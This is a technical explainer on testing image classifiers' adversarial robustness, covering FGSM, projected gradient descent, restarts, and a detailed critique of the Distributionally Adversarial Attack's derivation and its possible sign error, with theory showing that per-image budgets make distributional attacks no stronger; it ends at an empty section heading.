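# Distributionally adversarial attacks and projected gradient descent as tests of neural network robustness

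## How an attack is used to measure robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too slight for a person to see can turn a correct classification into a confident wrong one. Researchers have since called such an altered input an adversarial example. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed every pixel of a panda photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014).

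Their explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a 28 × 28 image and ε = 0.1, that is about 78m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is under 3m if the weights are all about equally large. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The attacker therefore needs the right direction for each pixel, which the gradient of the model's error supplies.

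### The budget and the count

A test of robustness must limit how much the attacker can change an image, because an attacker with no limit can fool any classifier. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε under the ℓ∞ norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the ℓ∞ distance between two images as the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The usual budget is 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Such a budget is an imperfect proxy for changes too small to alter what the image shows. With a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, for example, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

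Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each within a budget, ε. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy, and it means little unless the budget is stated. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The network classified 91.6% of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly, but none of them under attack at ε = 0.1. A second network, trained partly on adversarial examples of that size, classified 73.0% correctly under attack at ε = 0.1 but only 8.4% at ε = 0.2.

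Durgule's second network was made with adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Most of the models researchers use to compare attacks are trained this way, because almost any attack succeeds against an undefended network, so researchers can't use one to distinguish strong attacks from weak ones.

### Projected gradient descent

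For one image x with true label y, the attacker wants the allowed perturbation δ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so attacks approximate the solution.

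The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

On a linear two-class model this is the exact optimum. On a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a single long step can overshoot or head in a direction that stops being useful. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces it with many short steps:

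$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed region. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range. With ε = 0.3, for example, a pixel that started at 0.50 and reached 0.805 goes back to 0.80. The method is called "descent" even though the loss goes up, because it is descent on the negative loss. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from the original image.

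Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They started each run at a random point inside the budget, which is the main difference from the iterated FGSM of earlier work. On MNIST they took 40 or 100 steps of size 0.01, and on CIFAR-10 they took 7 or 20 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Step size and step count have to be chosen together because their product limits how far the attack can move a pixel. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget from the centre but not to cross the 0.6 from one edge to the other.

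The attacker must also choose the loss, and two are in common use. Both start from the logits Z, the raw scores that the network gives each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities p that sum to one. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label, −log p_y. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss works on the logits directly. In the form that PGD uses, it is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class:

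$$L_{CW} = \max_{i \ne y} Z_i - Z_y$$

This objective is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Carlini and Wagner designed the original version to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. Cross-entropy did worst of the seven objectives they compared, but that ranking does not carry over directly to PGD. Their attack minimised the perturbation's size and the objective together, so it had to balance the two, which PGD does not need to do.

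Cross-entropy has another weakness that does affect PGD: when a model is extremely confident in the right answer, the loss rounds to zero and its gradient gives no usable direction. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny gradient does no harm until rounding error swamps it, which happens on very confident networks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that a Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack using logits succeeded on every image on two small CIFAR-10 networks, whereas versions using softmax outputs or cross-entropy failed on some images, all with zero cross-entropy. On the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was slightly stronger. After 40 steps of PGD on MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the CW loss. Because the stronger loss depends on the model, a careful evaluation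 uses both.

### Why the lower figure is the better one

Once an attacker has found an allowed perturbation of an image that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust on that image, whatever algorithm produced the perturbation. A failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust there, since a better search might succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to show only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

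An attack can miss vulnerable images, but it cannot fool the model on an image that has no adversarial example within the budget, so the accuracy it leaves is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. When two attacks on the same model, with the same test images and budget, leave different accuracies, the lower one is the more accurate estimate. Lower bounds require mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner called sound but much harder to carry out.

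The bound for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues changed with the attack used, even though the network stayed the same. All the attacks had full access to the network and a budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, CW loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
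| PGD, cross-entropy | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Someone who had stopped at FGSM would have overstated the robustness of this network by at least 6.3 points.

The rule also applies to combining attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend taking the model's worst result on each image under any of the attacks, rather than using only the attack that is best on average. If one attack breaks 100 images and a second breaks 50 others, the model has 150 known failures, including 50 that the stronger attack missed. AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), uses the same approach.

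Models that behave randomly are the one exception. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a classifier that adds randomness to its predictions and may decline to answer. Over enough evaluations, it will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once. Counting that rejection as a successful attack would understate robustness, so for such models the evaluator has to estimate the probability of a correct prediction instead of looking for a single failure.

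Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, which PGD needs. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or only a substitute model for preparing examples that may also fool the target. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should be stronger. They were on the MNIST network, where the best black-box attack left accuracy at 95.4%.

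When the order is reversed, evaluators usually suspect gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods missed, or a larger budget fails to raise the success rate. On a masked model, PGD still gives a valid upper bound, but it may be too far above the true value to be useful.

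### What restarts do

Depending on where it starts, a run of PGD can stall at a poor local maximum of the loss. Evaluators therefore restart the attack from new random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

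Suppose one run breaks a particular vulnerable image with probability p. Then k independent runs break it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.05, a single run will nearly always fail. The probability of at least one success is 0.64 in twenty runs and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92, in fifty. If one attack breaks an image on the first try and another breaks it once in twenty tries, both will probably have broken it after fifty restarts each. An advantage seen in single runs can therefore shrink or vanish when both attacks get many restarts, and a comparison that gives one attack fifty runs and the other only one mostly measures the difference in the number of runs.

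The formula holds for each image separately, and p varies from image to image. Most images contribute nothing to the gain, either because every run breaks them or because none does. In the table above, going from one run to twenty lowered the 100-step figure by 2.5 points, or about 250 of the 10,000 test digits. The gain was smaller still in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), where a thousand restarts reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only marginally. The paper counts this plateau among the signs that the model does not mask its gradients. A plateau shows that more runs of the same attack, with the same loss, would break few additional images, but the true robust accuracy may still be lower. For example, an image with p = 0.00001 would survive a thousand runs 99 times in 100.

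### The claim that PGD is universal

Mądry and colleagues proposed that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If they were right, a model robust to PGD would be robust to every first-order attack, and there would be little reason to look for a better one.

Their main evidence came from running PGD on five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget and continuing until the loss levelled off. The runs found different perturbations, with angles between the end points close to 90 degrees. Yet the final losses were close together, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima. Networks trained against PGD also held up against the other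 attacks they tried, which they took as further support.

This evidence is weaker than the word "universal" suggests. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist but be hard to reach by gradient. All 100,000 runs used PGD, so the survey describes the maxima that PGD reaches, and a method that follows a different path could end elsewhere. Similar losses also don't guarantee the same classification. A ten-class network is certainly right when its cross-entropy is below 0.69 and certainly wrong above 2.30, but in between it depends on how the remaining probability is spread, so runs with nearly equal losses can fall on either side of the decision boundary. In their table, restarts lowered accuracy, which could not have happened if every run on an image had ended in the same classification.

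The wording of the claim was never quite settled either. The abstract of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes a guarantee against "any adversary" in one version and against "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the conference version. In a 2019 paper, Carlini, Mądry and colleagues recommend PGD as the starting point for ℓ∞ attacks and also write that "there is no universally strongest attack". The universality of PGD is best treated as a 2017 conjecture that attacks that optimise distributions, among other things, have since tested.

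### Three things called distributional

PGD attacks each image separately. A distributional attack optimises a probability distribution instead of a single perturbed input, but researchers use the term for three different setups, and not all of their results are comparable with PGD's.

In joint perturbation, the attacker changes a batch of test images together, so the change to one depends on the others. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA) of Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) does this by updating each image with PGD's gradient plus a term computed from the rest of the batch. Each image must still stay within its own ε, so the accuracy measured under DAA is an upper bound on the same robust accuracy that PGD bounds, and the lower of the two figures is the tighter bound.

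A shared budget changes what is measured, because it limits the average perturbation over the whole test set and lets the attacker perturb some images more than others. Durgule's network has 73.0% robust accuracy under a per-image limit of ε = 0.1. If the attacker instead leaves a random half of the images alone, where the network scores 86.0%, and attacks the other half at ε = 0.2, where it scores 8.4%, the average perturbation is still within 0.1 but the expected accuracy is 47%. The drop comes from the attacker's extra freedom, not from a weaker model or a better search. Zheng and colleagues state their optimisation problem with a limit on the distribution as a whole, but their algorithm clips each image to its own budget.

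An attacker can learn a separate distribution of perturbations for each image, fitted so that samples from it tend to fool the model, and then draw adversarial examples from it. If every perturbation stays within ε, the model's accuracy on these examples can be compared with its accuracy under PGD, although the two attacks may require quite different access to the model.

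## How the distributionally adversarial attack extends PGD

DAA keeps PGD's signed, clipped steps, but it adds terms to each image's loss gradient that depend on the other images in the batch.

Zheng and colleagues derive the extra terms from an optimisation problem over probability distributions. They object that PGD perturbs each image independently, although the usual aim of attacks and defences concerns the average loss over a whole data distribution. The derivation is their theoretical reason for expecting the extra terms to help.

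### From a loss to a distribution

The first step turns the classifier's loss into a probability distribution over images:

$$p(x) \propto \exp(-L(\theta, x, y))$$

When L is cross-entropy, exp(−L) is the softmax probability that the model gives the true label, so an image on which the model puts 90% on that label has nine times the density of an image on which it puts 10%. Zheng and colleagues treat p as the original data distribution, but this is only loosely correct. Noise that the model confidently assigns to the "right" class would also have a high density, although no such image occurs in the data.

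The attacker then looks for another distribution, μ, that lies close to p but has the highest possible "energy":

$$E(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[L(\theta, x, y)] + c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the expected loss. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log μ(x) − log p(x) over images drawn from μ. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as μ puts more probability where p has little. The constant c weights the divergence and was 1.1 in the main MNIST attack. The objective rewards divergence because earlier studies had found that adversarial examples lie mostly where the data distribution has low probability.

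"Close" here means within a fixed Wasserstein distance W2 of p. The algorithm replaces this limit with a clip on each image. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) instead keeps to a Wasserstein limit by dividing each input's probability mass among several candidate inputs.

### Moving a distribution uphill

To climb the energy, the attacker needs a version of gradient ascent that works on distributions. A Wasserstein gradient flow provides one. Picture μ as sand spread over the space of all images, and suppose that moving a grain costs its mass times the square of the distance. The first variation of the energy, written δE/δμ, measures how much the energy changes when someone adds a little sand at a given point. Each grain moves in the direction in which this quantity rises fastest:

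$$v(x) = \nabla_x \frac{\delta E}{\delta \mu}(x)$$

In the standard theory, the particles move in the direction that lowers the energy. Zheng and colleagues reverse this direction because an attacker wants to raise the energy.

The first variation of the expected loss at x is L(x), so this term moves each image along the gradient of its own loss, independently of the others. This is the PGD update before the sign and clipping steps. All the dependence between images therefore comes from the KL term, which contains the density μ(x), and that density depends on where the other images are.

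The paper states a theorem, without proof, that this flow solves the constrained problem if stopped at the right time. The stopping time is wrong as written. It is defined as the earliest time at which μ is within the allowed distance of p, which is time zero because μ starts at p. The intended time is presumably when μ reaches the limit of that distance. Even then, gradient ascent that stops at the edge of an allowed region may not have found the best point in it.

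### Test images as particles

A density over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit is too large to store, so the attacker represents μ by M equally weighted points called particles. Each particle is one test image in its current, perturbed state. After the particles have moved, their positions are the adversarial examples.

The KL term needs the density of μ, but a finite set of points has no density. Carrillo, Craig and Patacchini (2017), in *A Blob Method for Diffusion*, describe the same problem for diffusion equations, which would immediately spread out a set of point masses, so that "particles do not remain particles". They smooth the velocity, in effect treating each point as a small blob. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Particle-Optimization Framework for Scalable Bayesian Sampling*, brought this scheme and a second one, the discrete gradient flow, into machine learning.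 The two schemes became DAA-BLOB and DAA-DGF in the DAA paper, which Changyou Chen also co-wrote.

DAA-BLOB measures how close two images are with a kernel,

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\|x-x'\|_2^2/h\right)$$

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. Writing g_i for the loss gradient of image i, and α for the step size as before, the update is

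$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(g_i + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K(x_i,x_j)\,g_j + \nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big)$$

The first g_i is the direction PGD uses. The products K(x_i, x_j) g_j add the loss gradients of the other images, weighted more heavily for images closer to x_i. If brightening a certain pixel raises the loss on several similar digits, these products push the update toward brightening that pixel in x_i as well.

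The last part, the kernel gradient, works out to

$$\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j) = \frac{2}{h}\,(x_i - x_j)\,K(x_i,x_j)$$

It points from image j towards image i, so it pushes image i away from its neighbours. It doesn't depend on the classifier, so two images repel each other in the same way whatever the model outputs for them.

Both parts of the bracket come from Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang proposed in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) as a way to draw samples from a difficult distribution. In their method, all the particles sample the same distribution, and without repulsion they would collapse onto its peaks. *Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization for Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses the method similarly, with many perturbations of one input as the particles, to get more varied adversarial examples. DAA's particles are different images, each confined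 to a small box around its own original, so they can't collapse onto one another and the purpose of the repulsion is much less clear.

The bandwidth follows a rule that Zheng and colleagues took over from the sampling work:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{med}^2}{\ln M}$$

where med is the median distance between pairs of images in the batch. With this choice, two images at the median distance have a kernel value of exactly 1/M. In a batch of 200 that is 0.005. If most pairs are about that far apart, the kernel weights of the 199 other images add up to about 1, and the factor c/M then scales them down to about 0.0055. The neighbours' gradients together count for roughly half a percent as much as the image's own. Closer images do count for more (at half the median distance the kernel value is 0.27), but this term can change a pixel's direction only where the image's own gradient is very small or the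 neighbours' gradients are very large. Most of the difference between DAA-BLOB and PGD must then come from the repulsion.

### The second version, DAA-DGF

DAA-DGF breaks the flow into separate steps. At each one, the attacker chooses the distribution that maximises

$$E(\mu) - \frac{1}{2\tau}W_2^2(\mu_{\text{previous}}, \mu)$$

which is the energy minus a charge for moving. The time step τ sets how cheap movement is. Replacing the distributions with particles and simplifying gives

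$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(g_i - \frac{2\gamma c}{1+c}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{d_{ij}}{\lambda}-1\Big)e^{-d_{ij}/\lambda}(x_i-x_j)\Big)\Big)$$

Here d_ij is the squared distance between images i and j. The image's own gradient originally has a factor of 1 + c because log p is a function of the loss. Dividing everything by 1 + c moves this factor to the denominator of the second term without changing any signs.

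The other images' loss gradients no longer appear, so images influence each other only through their positions. The remaining force changes direction with distance, as Chen and colleagues point out for the sampling version. When d_ij is smaller than λ, the bracket is negative and image i moves away from image j. When d_ij is larger, image i moves towards image j, with a pull that fades at long range. Strictly, the attacker should set the strength of the force by solving for a set of multipliers at every step, but Zheng and colleagues replace the product of these multipliers with a constant, γ, for simplicity.

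### Batches, shuffling and cost

Ideally the particles would be the whole test set, since more of them represent the distribution better. But every image interacts with every other, so M images require M² kernel values at each step, or 100 million for the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Zheng and colleagues therefore work in batches of 100 to 200:

1. Start each image at its original or at a random point within its budget.
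2. Shuffle the test images and divide them into batches of M.
3. Update every batch for a fixed number of steps, using either of the two formulas.
4. Shuffle again and repeat, for R rounds in all.

For instance, an attack of 200 steps in ten rounds keeps each image with the same batch for 20 steps before moving it to another. N test images form N/M batches of M images, so a step over the whole test set needs NM kernel values. For 10,000 digits in batches of 200, that is 2 million values, a fiftieth of the number needed without batches.

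DAA computes one loss gradient per image per step, as PGD does. These gradients usually take up most of the running time, and Liu and Wang note that computing the kernel can take little time by comparison when there are a few hundred particles. Comparing DAA and PGD at the same number of steps is therefore close to comparing them at the same running time.

Zheng and colleagues call the subsampling unbiased, which is roughly true of the sum inside the update but not of the step itself. A random batch gives about the right average, although an image always belongs to its own batch. The step takes the sign of that average, and noise can flip the sign. Whether DAA fools the network on a particular image therefore depends partly on which other images share its batch. Restarting DAA changes those other images as well as the starting point.

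### When DAA is the same as PGD

If c = 0, the extra terms in both updates vanish and PGD is left.

The other case is a batch of one image. In DAA-DGF the only difference in the sum is x_i − x_i, so the force is zero. In DAA-BLOB the kernel of an image with itself is 1 and its kernel gradient is 0, which leaves

$$g_i + c\,g_i = (1+c)\,g_i$$

This has the same signs as g_i, so the step is the same as PGD's. (The bandwidth rule divides by ln 1 = 0 here, but any positive h gives the same result because an image's kernel with itself is always 1.) Without the sign function, DAA-BLOB on a single image would be gradient ascent with a larger step.

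### An example with two pixels

Take two "images" of one pixel each, with brightness x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.7. Their loss gradients are 0.001 and 0.02, so brightening either pixel raises its loss. Let c = 1, M = 2 and h = 0.04. The squared distance is 0.04, so the kernel value is e⁻¹, or about 0.368. For the first image, the kernel gradient is

$$\frac{2}{0.04}\times(0.5-0.7)\times 0.368 \approx -3.7$$

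The factor c/M halves this, and the full directions are as follows.

| Part of the direction | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own loss gradient | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Kernel-weighted gradients, after c/M | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Kernel gradient, after c/M | −1.839 | 1.839 |
| Sum | −1.834 | 1.870 |
| Step under PGD | up | up |
| Step under DAA-BLOB | down | up |

With a step size of 0.01, PGD moves the pixels to 0.51 and 0.71, while DAA-BLOB moves them to 0.49 and 0.71. The DAA-BLOB step lowers the loss on the first image by about 0.00001, which is useful only if it allows later steps to reach a higher loss. The bandwidth rule would give h = 0.058 here instead of 0.04, but the directions would not change.

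DAA-DGF can make the images in the same pair repel or attract each other, depending on λ. With c = 1 and γ = 1, they repel each other at λ = 0.08, which sends the first pixel down, and attract each other at λ = 0.02, which sends it up.

One-pixel images exaggerate the repulsion, because the distance between real images adds up over hundreds of pixels and makes h much larger. A rough estimate for MNIST shows that it can still matter. Suppose that two digits are typically 10 apart in Euclidean distance. In a batch of 200, h is then about 19. At a pixel where one digit is 0.3 brighter than the average of the others, with c = 1.1 and every kernel value near 0.005, the repulsion is about

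$$1.1\times\frac{2}{19}\times 0.005\times 0.3 \approx 0.00017$$

*Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020) reports that most components of the loss gradient on MNIST lie between 0.00001 and 0.0001. On these assumptions, the repulsion alone would determine the direction in which many pixels change.

The sign function also discards how strongly each pixel matters. Liu and Tsang changed this last stage of the update. They divide the combined direction by its largest component, multiply by a number b and round each component to a nonzero whole number. With b = 100 and a step size of 0.01, a pixel with a tenth of the largest component moves by 0.1. The pixel with the largest component would move by 1, but the clip stops it at the edge of its budget. Setting b = 1 restores the original attack. The same change can be made to PGD, so any benefit from it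 does not come from the attack's use of distributions.

Some visual evidence suggests that DAA searches differently from PGD. Zheng and colleagues show ten MNIST digits on which DAA succeeded and PGD, with 50 random starts, failed. PGD's changes are scattered over the whole image, whereas DAA's are concentrated around the digit. But they chose the ten digits for this difference in outcome, so the pictures don't show what either attack does to a typical image.

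### The sign of the repulsion

Under the stated objective, the images should attract each other, not repel each other. The check below does not come from a published source, so this section gives it in full.

Begin with the energy. The definition of p means that log p(x) equals −L(x) plus a constant. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$E(\mu) = (1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[L] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log\mu] + \text{constant}$$

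The average of log μ is the negative entropy of μ, and it rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated. For a uniform distribution over an interval of width w, it equals −ln w, so halving the width raises it by about 0.69. Maximising this energy should therefore raise the losses and also bunch the images together.

The kernel formula leads to the same answer. Liu and Wang proved that, among the movements their kernel allows, the direction

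$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\big[K(x,x')\nabla_{x'}\log p(x') + \nabla_{x'}K(x,x')\big]$$

reduces the KL divergence fastest. Liu (2017), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Gradient Flow*, showed that the divergence never rises when particles follow it continuously. To increase the divergence, the attacker has to go the other way, along −φ. Since the gradient of log p is minus the gradient of L, this is

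$$-\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\big[K(x,x')\nabla_{x'}L(x') - \nabla_{x'}K(x,x')\big]$$

| Term | Sign that raises the stated energy | Sign in the printed DAA-BLOB update |
|---|---|---|
| Own loss gradient | + | + |
| Kernel-weighted loss gradients | + | + |
| Kernel gradient | − | + |

The discrepancy comes from two sign errors. Zheng and colleagues give the gradient of the KL divergence as φ instead of −φ. They then replace the gradient of log p with the gradient of the loss, although their definition of p makes it the negative of that gradient. The two errors cancel in the kernel-weighted gradients. The kernel gradient contains no log p, so only the first error affects it, and its sign ends up reversed. The first error probably came from Chen and colleagues, who had already printed the same expression without its minus sign.

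With the corrected sign, the first pixel in the example goes up and the second goes down, so they move towards each other. DAA-DGF has the same problem at short range. It pushes nearby images apart, but the objective it starts from only rewards concentration and penalizes movement, and neither term would have that effect.

The published conference version also has the plus sign, as does the formula that Liu and Tsang reprint. However, the accuracy figures come from code, and Zheng, Chen and Ren released scripts for both versions of the attack. If those scripts use a minus sign, the printed plus is only a misprint.

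Taken as printed, the update fits a different objective. Define a distribution p⁺ proportional to exp(+L), which is densest where the model does worst, and subtract the divergence from it instead of adding one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[L] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p^{+}) = (1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[L] + c\,\mathrm{entropy}(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

Zheng and colleagues justify the KL term by arguing that adversarial data should move as far as possible from the original distribution. This argument does not support an update that pushes images apart, though raising the losses while keeping the images spread out is a reasonable goal.

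The printed goal may even be better than the stated problem, which breaks down if taken literally. The divergence of μ from p becomes infinite as soon as μ places any probability on a single point. An attacker could therefore make the energy infinite by moving the probability in one tiny patch to the patch's centre, which takes almost no transport and barely changes the average loss. Convexity in μ, which Zheng and colleagues count in the energy's favour, makes the energy easier to minimise, but the attacker is maximising it.

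This doesn't invalidate DAA's results, since an image misclassified within the perturbation budget counts as broken whichever sign the attacker uses. But the derivation gives no reason to expect DAA to break more images than PGD, so that has to be tested by experiment. Comparing DAA with PGD would not isolate the effect of the repulsion, because PGD lacks both of DAA-BLOB's extra terms. Isolating it would require running DAA-BLOB again with the kernel gradient removed, and once more with its sign reversed.

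## What theory says about optimising distributions

If each image has its own budget for changes, an attacker gains nothing by optimising a distribution, because the best separate attacks do as much damage as the best joint attack. A joint attacker can do more damage when the images share one budget, because some images can then be changed more.

### Separate budgets

Take N test images and let B_i be the set of allowed versions of image i, for example everything within 0.3 of the original under the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who chooses all N perturbed images together wants the largest average loss. It equals the average of the largest losses:

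$$\max_{x'_1\in B_1,\dots,x'_N\in B_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(x'_i,y_i)\;=\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{x'_i\in B_i}L(x'_i,y_i)$$

The loss on image i can't exceed the largest loss in B_i, whatever the attacker chooses, so the left side can't exceed the right. The attacker can also reach the right side by picking the highest-loss image in every B_i at once, because the choice for one image doesn't restrict the choices for the others. The two sides are therefore equal.

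Besides separate limits, the proof requires a model whose output on one image does not depend on the other images. A network with batch normalisation in training mode fails this condition because it rescales each image's activations using the mean and variance of the whole batch. Evaluators normally freeze these statistics before testing, which satisfies the condition.

The same argument works for counting errors, with L equal to 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The most errors that either joint or separate attacks can cause is then the number of images that have an adversarial example within their own budget.

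Choosing perturbations at random doesn't help either. If the attacker draws the perturbed version of image i from a probability distribution q_i over B_i, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses in B_i, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q_i}[L(x',y_i)]=\int_{B_i}L(x',y_i)\,dq_i(x')\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B_i}L(x',y_i)$$

Suppose that three perturbations of an image have losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5. Choosing among them with equal probability gives an expected loss of 1.2, while always choosing the third gives 2.5. The expected loss is linear in q_i, the distribution over perturbations of image i, so putting all the probability on a perturbation with the highest loss maximises it. Correlating the perturbations of different images does not change the expected average loss, because the average has one term per image and each term's expected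 value depends only on that image's own distribution.

Randomising can help an attacker who has to commit to a strategy before the defender picks a model, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a white-box test, the model is already fixed and the attacker knows what it is, so randomising doesn't offer this advantage.

When each image has its own perturbation budget, a distributional attack can beat PGD only by searching better. This is possible because PGD can get stuck at a poor local maximum, and the influence of other images might move it away, much as a restart does. Theory doesn't establish which search is better in practice, but it does show that PGD doesn't miss anything merely because it treats images one at a time.

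### The same result for whole distributions

A test set is a finite sample, and theorists usually want a statement about the distribution behind it. The Wasserstein distance W∞ provides one. Two distributions are within ε of each other in W∞ if someone can turn one into the other without moving any probability mass farther than ε, apart from a part of total probability zero. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that

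$$\sup_{W_\infty(\mu,\mu')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu'}[\varphi(x)]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\varphi(x')\Big]$$

where φ is the loss for a fixed model and a fixed label. On the left, an attacker replaces the distribution μ of one class with another distribution, μ′. On the right, an attacker perturbs each input separately by at most ε. Applying the identity to each class in turn covers the whole data distribution and keeps the labels unchanged.

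The identity requires a non-negative loss that is "upper semi-analytic", a technical condition that every Borel measurable function meets, so practically any non-negative loss qualifies. A best perturbation is guaranteed to exist for each input if the loss meets the stronger condition of upper semicontinuity, which means that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at nearby points. Cross-entropy on a network with continuous layers meets this condition because it is continuous.

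If the loss is discontinuous, there may be no best perturbation. Suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 0.5, and the attacker can change the brightness by at most 0.3. Let the loss equal the brightness below 0.8 and drop to zero from 0.8 upwards. A single perturbation can bring the loss as close to 0.8 as the attacker likes, but never to 0.8 itself, so no perturbation is best. The average loss over a distribution of perturbations can't exceed 0.8 either.

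Pydi and Jog compare four attackers: one who takes the worst point near each input, one who follows a fixed rule for moving inputs, one whose rule may be random, and one who moves the whole distribution by up to a set W∞ distance. A random rule can cause at least as much expected loss as a fixed one, and moving the distribution can cause at least as much as either. If the loss is upper semicontinuous, all four cause the same expected loss. This is the population version of the linearity argument above.

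Part of their work repairs the definitions. The set of all points within ε of a Borel set is not always Borel, so the usual formula for adversarial risk did not always have a well-defined value, which made some earlier proofs incorrect. This problem does not arise when testing a finite set of images, because the average is then a finite sum.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) had already derived the basic equivalence for losses that are continuous or take only finitely many values. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) credits Staib and Jegelka (2017) with interpreting ordinary adversarial training as a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over distributions close to the data.

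Gradient flows lead to the same conclusion. *Adversarial flows*, by Weigand, Roith and Burger, studies the continuous path that the steps of a signed-gradient attack approach as the step size shrinks. If the attacker raises only the expected loss, each particle follows the path it would have followed alone, as it does under the loss term in DAA's energy.

### The limit that DAA states and the one it applies

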